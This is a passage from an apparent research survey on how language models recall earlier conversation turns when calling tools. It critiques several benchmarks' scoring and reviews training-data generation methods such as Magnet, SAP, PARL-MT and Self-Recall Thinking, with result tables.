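
The missing-parameter conversations do contain a small test of recall. In one, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. The next message supplies the ticker, AAPL, and the correct call is then

`place_order(AAPL, 150, 100)`

with the ticker from the latest message and the other two values from the one before. The missing-function conversations are similar, in that the tool becomes available a turn late and the model has to go back to the request. In both cases, though, the source turn is adjacent.

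Liu and Han looked at the turn where the value is missing and the model is supposed to ask for it. The reference solution contains no calls on that turn, and the scoring software skips any turn without reference calls, so a model that guesses a ticker gets the same credit as one that asks. On all the other turns, a model that makes no call fails. A model that asks once and then asks again to confirm the order therefore fails the whole conversation, because the script can't reply and moves on.

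They derived a better measure from the same data. Each incomplete request has a complete version in the base category, so they could check whether the model acted when it had everything it needed and held back when it didn't. They counted only attempts to change something, such as placing an order or writing a file, and not lookups. A model that always acts scores 50, as does one that never acts. The table gives percentages for the 223 usable pairs.

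| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

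gpt-5.4 ranked sixth of the seven models on the official score but was the best at telling a complete request from an incomplete one. Its lead is small and could be due to chance, since the top six models on this skill are within five points of each other. The official ranking is only weakly related to this skill, and that result is more robust than gpt-5.4's lead. When the models didn't call a function, they asked for the missing information or reported the missing tool about 86% of the time.

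These results are much better than those for missing values in *ToolHaystack*, where the highest score was 31.8%. The models here are newer, but they could also reply in words, which *ToolHaystack*'s prompt didn't allow. This supports the suspicion that the prompt caused many of the invented values in *ToolHaystack*.

Another experiment shows how much the official score can change for reasons unrelated to memory. Liu and Han added a short instruction to gpt-5.4's input, telling it to act as soon as it had enough information and not to ask questions or refuse. Its score rose by 13.5 points (from 31.5 to 45.0) on the missing-parameter conversations, by 16 points on the missing-function ones, and by 23.5 points on a set of 153 base conversations. Its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones didn't detectably change.

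They then examined the 83 conversations that had changed from fail to pass. In about 55% of them, the model had originally stopped acting partway through. In one trading conversation, it asked for the ticker, received TSLA and handled the next two turns correctly. It then made no calls for the next three turns, although the user wanted to buy another stock, check the order and send a message. With the instruction, it did all three. Someone who saw only the original score might well have concluded that gpt-5.4 loses track of long conversations.

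Some models also score lower because the scripted user can't answer their questions. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced the script with one that could answer a question with yes, no or a repeat of the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average over the four categories rose from 49.1 to 53.5. It passed 29 of the 101 conversations in which it received an answer, up from 11 of the same conversations with the original script. Part of this gain may come from the repeated requests, which put the user's values back at the end of the prompt. Models that rarely asked questions gained almost nothing. So did some that asked often, including Qwen3-8B, which received 122 answers but had the same score as before.

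### The memory tasks in version 4

Version 4, from July 2025, added web search and memory. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, these new tasks make up 40% of the overall score and the multi-turn conversations 30%. If the four multi-turn categories count equally, the long-context one makes up 7.5%. A model whose long-context score fell from 66 to 33 would then lose only about 2.5 points overall, so a problem with long conversations would be hard to spot from the overall score.

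The memory tasks are more relevant to a system that stores facts outside the prompt. Wizwand's *Agentic memory on BFCL V4* lists the scores of two open models from 2025 on three kinds of memory. The first is a key-value store, where the model needs a fact's name to retrieve it. The second is a vector store, which finds facts by similarity of meaning. The third is a running summary.

| Model | Key-value | Vector | Summary | Average |
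|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1.5-30B-A3B | 16.77 | 16.77 | 40.00 | 24.52 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 10.97 | 16.13 | 41.94 | 23.01 |

Both models did more than twice as well with a summary as with either store. Summaries did badly on long conversations in Cherif's comparison. The results may differ because the leaderboard's memory tasks involve shorter interactions. A summary of a short history can still contain most of the facts, and the model has it without searching.

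With a store, the model can fail in more ways. It may never save the fact, save it under a name it doesn't look under later, or find it and not use it. The scores don't separate these failures, but *Mem2ActBench* at least separates finding a fact from using it.

### Conversations between people in CONFETTI

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses 109 conversations that people acted out, with 313 user turns and 86 tools. The users follow up on earlier requests, correct themselves, switch goals and leave things implicit, which is closer to real use than a script in which every message contains the values needed for its tool calls.

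*CONFETTI* also evaluates models differently, by giving them a recorded conversation up to a given turn and having them write the next call. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, a model's early mistakes spoiled its later turns. That can't happen when the earlier replies are recorded, which removes one of the main rival explanations for a wrong argument late in a conversation. The drawback is that a deployed model does have to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

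Scores were low. Amazon's Nova Pro did best with 40.0%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35.5% and Llama 3.1 405B with 33.2%. Alkhouli and colleagues found that some models coped well with long conversations while others struggled. Models also differed in how many available tools they could handle, with some managing more than 20. All the models did badly on chained calls.

The split by length fits the results from *LongFuncEval*, where one model's performance hardly changed and others' dropped sharply. But Alkhouli and colleagues compared different conversations, and the longer ones probably contain more corrections and changes of goal. The conversations are also short, averaging fewer than three user turns. A model that does worse on the longer ones may be failing because the user changed their mind two messages ago, rather than because of the amount of text. Every model also did badly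 on chained calls, so some of the low scores would have been low at any length.

### Later requests in ToolTurns

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a larger and more recent test, scores each request in a conversation separately, which at least shows where the failures happen. It has 2,620 problems built from 1,827 tools. Each conversation has three requests, and the first is deliberately vague. For example, one user asks when an upcoming big game is without naming the sport or the team. The model being tested has to ask questions to learn that the user means a Lakers basketball game in October. A language model plays the user, answers these questions and then writes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation so far.

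Another language model judges whether each request succeeded. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at each position and the percentage of conversations in which all three succeeded.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
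| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, but the results don't fit very well with models losing context as the history grows. If that were the cause, we would expect the second follow-up, which has a longer history, to be clearly harder than the first. Averaged over the nine models, success fell from 67.9% on the first request to 59.7% on the first follow-up, and then only to 59.0% on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B improved by about three points from the first follow-up to the second, and only GPT-4o-mini dropped by more than five.

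The scoring may cause part of the decline. The judge is given only the calls and results from the current request. Suppose a model found the Lakers' team number while answering the first request and correctly reuses it for the second. The judge has no record of where the number came from and may treat it as invented. A model could therefore lose points for the recall that a long dependency requires. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that the drop doesn't isolate the effect of depending on earlier turns. They haven't measured how many verdicts the problem changed. The judge's verdicts on whether requests succeeded agreed substantially but far from perfectly with human judgments (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

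Some of the other differences are also unrelated to memory. In 56% of its conversations, GPT-OSS-120B wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of using the required closing call, which left the request open. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest decline, but its score on the first request was also the lowest, so it had less room to fall. It made fewer calls than any other model and sometimes stopped before finishing the task.

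Scores for whole conversations are low mostly because a model has to complete all three requests. If Opus's successes on the three requests were independent, it would complete all of them in about 34% of conversations. It completed all of them in 39.8%, so its failures tend to fall in the same conversations. This could be because some sets of tools are harder, or because getting the first request right gives the model useful material for the next two. If the second explanation is correct, the conversation history helps more than it hurts in at least some conversations.

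### What a test of distance would need

None of these benchmarks varies the gap between a fact and the request that needs it while keeping both the same, as Kate and colleagues did for older models. Results for the strongest current models are also incomplete. Kovalenko and Redchych had a $100 budget for commercial models, which covered all the planned runs of Claude Haiku 5.5 but only some of those of Sonnet 5.5. They estimated that one run would cost $87 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $193 with Fable 5.1, and left both for later. The strongest model tested in *ToolTurns* is Opus 4.8.

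The Berkeley conversations could be adapted fairly easily to test recall. The missing-parameter category already consists of complete requests with one value removed. If that value were moved to an earlier message instead, the model would have to recall it to make the call. The complete version of the request in the base category would show whether the model could make the call when no recall was needed. Placing the value one, two or three turns back would measure the effect of distance, and putting crowded folders in between would add tokens without adding turns.

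A few conversations already work like this by accident. When Liu and Han checked the pairs by hand, they found three in which the supposedly missing value, such as an access code, had appeared earlier in the dialogue. The model should recall the value and act, but it may fail under the official scoring if it does. The script then supplies the value anyway, which leaves the model with nothing to do, and a turn without a call counts as an error.

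## Training models to use earlier turns

Models learn to call tools partly from example conversations, but much of the public training data gives them little practice at using information from earlier turns. Many examples contain a single request, and many of the longer ones contain calls that don't depend on each other. Training on conversations with more links between turns raises multi-turn scores, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear whether this training improves recall of values from much earlier turns, because the scores also reflect other skills.

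### What the training data leaves out

Early work on generating training data mostly produced single-turn examples, according to *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*. In these examples, the model responds to one request, so it has no earlier turn to recall.

Training on requests that take several calls doesn't necessarily teach a model to use earlier turns. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets and found 5.7 multi-call requests with independent calls for every one in which a call needs another's result. A request for the weather in Lisbon, Porto and Faro, for example, takes three calls, none of which uses another's result.

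Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, measured how far values travel between turns. For an argument $v$, they define

$$L(v) = \text{turn}(v) - \text{origin}(v)$$

where $\text{turn}(v)$ is the turn that uses the value and $\text{origin}(v)$ is the turn in which it first appeared. In the office example, $L$ is 3. In two public datasets, ToolACE and APIGen-MT, values travelled only short distances and few arguments came from an earlier turn at all.

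Training examples can also teach a model to guess arguments. *ToolWeave* (2026) reports that when a language model writes a whole training conversation at once, it often includes arguments that neither the user nor a tool has supplied. Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.75% on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tests after training on ToolWeave's more carefully planned conversations, and 23.50% after training on an earlier dataset.

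How developers split the data into training samples may matter too. Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *PARL-MT* that training often cuts a conversation into separate samples, each with one call to predict. Each sample leaves out the user's later requests, so the model gets no practice at judging which details will matter. This is a bigger problem for a model that has to write summaries than for one that keeps the whole transcript and can look back when it needs a detail.

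Too little practice during training is a plausible cause of poor recall, as it was for the older voice-assistant models. But adding more calls that depend on earlier ones is not enough by itself. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 979 examples each, one from public data and the other from their own synthetic data, which had a larger share of dependent calls. In multi-turn conversations, the version trained on public data chose the right tool for 47.9% of its calls on average, compared with 39.6% for the version trained on synthetic data. The public data probably covered a wider range of tools, which may explain the difference.

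### How Magnet builds a conversation

Magnet, a method from Yin and colleagues, sets a sequence of functions before generating any conversation, which gives some control over the dependencies between calls.

Magnet starts with 5,011 functions. For each one, it samples 30 others of the same kind and uses the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which could follow from the function's output. For example, a function that lists flights by airport code could follow one that finds an airport's code. Magnet uses these judgments to build a graph with arrows from each function to those that depend on it. A random walk of seven steps along the arrows then gives a draft sequence of turns.

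Magnet edits this sequence to make it harder. *Merging* joins neighbouring turns with a probability of 0.3, so one request needs several functions, such as looking up a distance and setting up navigation with it. *Insertion* adds a function that needs the result of an existing one. *Splitting* creates a turn that lacks a necessary function or value, so the model has to ask for it.

Insertion creates a long dependency when the new function goes into a later turn. Suppose that the first turn of a draft looks up the distance from San Francisco to San Mateo. After two insertions, the plan might look like this (the middle turns and the values are invented):

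```
Turn 1  get_distance(from_loc="San Francisco", to_loc="San Mateo")  → 20 miles
        convert_unit(in_value=20, ...)                              → 32 km   (inserted)
Turn 2  get_weather(location="San Mateo")                           → 17 °C
Turn 3  find_restaurant(location="San Mateo")                       → 6 results
Turn 4  cities_by_range(city="San Francisco", range=20)             (inserted)
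```

The unit conversion is a nested call within the first turn. Three turns later, when the most recent results are about restaurants, the user might ask, "Which other cities are within that distance of San Francisco?" The search for cities would then need the same 20 miles.

A language model then works through the plan one turn at a time. It writes a user request for the planned function, then a call with actual arguments, which the software runs before the next turn. Some planned long dependencies may become short ones or end up with a placeholder instead of a value, because the model writes each call with a list of the earlier functions but only the previous turn's results. In turn 4, it would have the restaurants but not the 20 miles. Its instructions also favour requests that build on the latest result, with phrases such as "the location you just found".

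The next stage can repair some of these. Gemini 1.5 Pro now acts as a *teacher* whose responses another model will learn from. It works through the conversation and receives the planned call as a hint after each request. If a hint contains a placeholder, the teacher is instructed to look for the value in all previous turns.

Yin and colleagues also generate bad conversations, using the mistakes of a model they have already trained on the good ones. They run this model ten times on each task, and a judge picks out the wrong calls. The judge's list of errors includes failing to properly use a value from the history. They then give the model a wrong call as a hint, and it produces a conversation containing that mistake.

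*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the good conversations and adjusts the model to make the responses in them more likely. *Preference optimisation* uses the pairs of good and bad conversations and adjusts the model to favour the good one in each pair.

Even this dataset gives models limited practice at recalling early turns. Only 7,800 of the 34,000 fine-tuning examples have more than one turn, and those average 4.7 turns. The maximum length in training was 8,172 tokens, less than the shortest conversations in *LongFuncEval*.

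### What insertion adds

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on successive versions of the data and tested it on the Berkeley leaderboard's four multi-turn categories. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, and the scores are percentages.

| Training | Average | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
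| Sequences from the graph | 12.8 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Merging | 20.6 | 26.5 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Insertion | 29.3 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Splitting | 33.4 | 47.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 37.9 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 28.0 |

Insertion raised the average score from 20.6 to 29.3. The base score rose from 26.5 to 42.0, or 31 more conversations out of 200, which is far too many to be chance. The long-context score rose from 19.0 to 24.0, or ten more conversations, which could be partly chance.

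Practice with nested calls probably contributed more to these gains than better recall did. Insertion creates both nested calls, such as the unit conversion, and long dependencies, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. However, the Berkeley conversations rarely need a value from far back. Merging, which creates dependencies only within a turn, also raised the long-context score by more than insertion did.

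The final model still scored 46% lower on long-context conversations than on base ones, whereas GPT-4o scored 7% lower. One reason may be that the training inputs were only up to about 8,000 tokens long, so the model was never trained to find a file name in a very long listing.

The hints were the most valuable part of the method. When the teacher worked without them, the fine-tuned model averaged 18.9 instead of 33.4. This suggests that the teacher often got the calls wrong on its own, which is consistent with its score of only 20.8 on the same tests.

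### Training on the benchmark's own functions

Magnet's functions include the code for the tools in the Berkeley multi-turn tests. Yin and colleagues rewrote the tools' names and descriptions, so the model didn't train on them exactly as they appear in the tests. It could still have learned how the tools behave, for example what a file system returns after a file is moved.

Yin and colleagues checked for overlap between the training and test sequences. Only 0.3% of the base sequences had an exact match, and no sequences in the other categories did. Matches between pairs of neighbouring functions were also uncommon, at 5.3%. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers.

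They also trained a model using only the Berkeley functions. It averaged 20.5, compared with 37.5 for the full set, and they rightly conclude that the other functions contributed a lot. But 20.5 is also far above the 5.4 that the 14B model scored before training. If they used that model here, as the comparison suggests, practice on the benchmark's own functions could account for nearly half of the total gain. Training on everything except the Berkeley functions would have better tested whether the skill transfers.

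Some of the benefit of training does transfer. The 14B model's success rate rose from 51.7% to 73.3% on ToolQuery, a benchmark whose functions were not in the training data. But ToolQuery has only 60 tasks and doesn't measure recall over long distances. The results for fine-tuned models in *ToolHaystack* show that good performance in short conversations may not carry over to longer ones.

### Making a request depend on the history

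The turns in a training conversation can be linked without requiring the model to recall earlier ones. Liang and colleagues use a rule called Anchor Linkage, which requires every request after the first to include a concrete value from the previous turn, such as a transaction number. If the language model writing the request leaves the value out, the software can add it. This keeps the conversation on topic, but it also puts the value in the latest message, so the model being trained doesn't have to look back for it.

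SAP, the method of Tian and colleagues, does the opposite. One language model plans the conversation and tags each argument with its source, such as an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or a new value in the current request. A second model fills in the values. The software runs each call immediately, and the model retries only failed calls. A third model writes the user's messages, which must refer to any value from an earlier turn with a phrase such as "that file" instead of repeating it.

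In one example, the user asks for a list of the accounts they follow and then posts a tweet. The third request is "Now mention all the accounts I follow in that tweet." The correct call needs the tweet's number from the previous turn and the list of accounts from the turn before that.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 such conversations. They also trained it on the same amount of data made without the source tags. The scores are again percentages on the Berkeley multi-turn tests.

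| Training | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Without tags | 29.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| With tags | 38.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 36.0 |

The tags produced most of the gain on base conversations and all of the gain on long-context ones. In a separate trial of the data generator, 29.5% of arguments came from earlier tool results when the generator used tags, and none did when it chose sources freely. These results are better evidence that links between turns matter than Magnet's ablation is, because the amount of data stayed the same and the tags mainly changed where the arguments came from.

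This result still doesn't show that the model got better at recalling early turns. The untrained model scored almost as well on long-context conversations as on base ones, so extra text wasn't its main problem. Like Magnet, SAP generated its training conversations with the benchmark's own services. It did the same for τ²-bench, where the score rose only from 32.2 to 35.1.

Tian and colleagues calculated $L(v)$ for the training data but didn't split the test scores by it, which would have shown whether the model improved on distant values or only on recent ones. *Turnslide* (2026) lets developers set the distribution of conversation lengths and tool sequences in advance, which could provide more long examples. But a 20-turn conversation trains distant recall only if a late call needs something from an early turn.

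### Writing a progress note before each call

In PARL-MT, Chai and colleagues train models to write a short note before each call, summarizing the conversation so far and planning what comes next. In the first phase, a language model writes example notes for existing conversations, covering the user's aim, earlier calls and important arguments. A copy of the model to be trained then tries to reproduce the correct call from the note, without the conversation. Chai and colleagues keep only the notes for which the copy succeeds and use them for fine-tuning.

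This is a sensible check that the note contains the values needed for the next call, but a note could pass while omitting an order number that the user will need five turns later. The risk is smaller than with repeated summaries because the model writes each new note from the history itself, so a later note can still include the number.

The second phase uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns higher rewards. At each step, the model writes a note, then makes its call using only the note, the current request and the tool descriptions. It earns rewards for well-formed calls and completed tasks, with a small penalty for each action.

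Chai and colleagues tested tool calls on τ-bench and two of the Berkeley categories, base and missing-parameter, but not on the long-context category. The table gives average scores, in percent, over τ-bench's airline and retail tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | xLAM-2-3B | xLAM-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 25.5 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 26.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on notes only | 15.6 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
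| Reinforcement learning with notes only | 19.0 | 26.0 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on notes, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 28.5 | 46.8 |
| Full PARL-MT | 23.9 | 31.5 | 51.9 |

For the two weaker models, neither phase helped much alone, but together they added six or seven points. This makes sense if a model has to learn to write good notes before it can benefit from relying on them. For xLAM-2-8B, either phase alone gave most of the gain. On the airline tasks, prompting that model to reason first scored 42.0%, compared with 38.0% for PARL-MT.

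The Berkeley results were much weaker. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 9.5% to 13.0% on base conversations, and the other two models gained about one percentage point, or two conversations out of 200. The method also requires an extra round of text generation before every call.

Higher scores after reinforcement learning may reflect better recovery from errors rather than better recall. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put a model in identical situations before and after such training. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game, but immediately after a deliberate error it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%, so the training had mainly taught the model to recover. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the model had few steps to finish. Some of PARL-MT's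 gain on τ-bench may also come from recovery, because a model that looks up the wrong reservation, notices and tries again can still pass.

### Quoting earlier turns before answering

Self-Recall Thinking trains a model to copy the useful earlier turns into its reasoning before it answers. In an example from *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model quotes the turns containing the customer's membership tier, the $180 price and the branch, then works out the answer.

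Pang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet identify the smallest set of earlier turns that each question needed and write out the reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B first on shortened histories and then on full ones. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct formatting, a good answer and the right choice of turns. If $J$ is the number of turns that the model correctly quotes, divided by the number that are in either its selection or the reference set, the reward for choosing turns is

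$$2.5J - 1.25$$

A model that quotes everything therefore scores badly, as does one that misses a necessary turn.

The selection of training dialogues may work against distant recall. Each dialogue had 8 to 32 turns and needed at least one pair of turns with a score above 0.6, where the score is

$$0.6 \times \text{similarity} + 0.4\,e^{-0.15d}$$

and $d$ is the distance in turns. An adjacent turn passes with a similarity of 0.43, but a turn ten back needs 0.85 and one thirty back needs 0.99, which means almost identical wording. "What's the weather like at the office?" would hardly match a distant message about a hotel in Lisbon that also mentions the office. Other questions in a selected dialogue may still have distant sources, but the filter doesn't favour them. The same score determined which turns stayed in the shortened histories.

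On a test set of long dialogues, the trained model reached an F1 of 78.4, compared with 75.0 for the best alternative. It also scored 2.5 points higher than the best alternative on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that don't depend on a conversation, so part of the improvement probably doesn't come from better recall of earlier turns.

The ablation measured how often the model recalled the right turns and how often it answered correctly:

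| Version | Recall (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| Without written reasoning | 89.1 | 76.0 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 74.1 |
| Without fine-tuning | 81.0 | 72.2 |

Training improved recall more than it improved the answers. In 8-turn dialogues, 56.1% of the model's errors were wrong answers despite correct recall, and 38.5% involved missing or wrong recall. In 32-turn dialogues, these shares were 38.8% and 55.1%. Recall problems therefore made up the larger share of errors in the longer dialogues, but Pang and colleagues report only shares of errors and group them by dialogue length rather than by distance to the needed turn.

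They also turned the method into a training-free strategy for commercial models. In dialogues of 24 turns or more, it raised accuracy by 1.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.3% for Qwen-Max and 2.7% for DeepSeek-V3.

None of these experiments involved tool calls. Quoting a turn that contains an order number would put the number right before the call, much like the lists of known values that helped GPT-5 with chains of functions. This would work well for a sentence the user typed, but a tool result can be thousands of tokens long. The model would have to quote only the field it needs, which this method doesn't train it to do.
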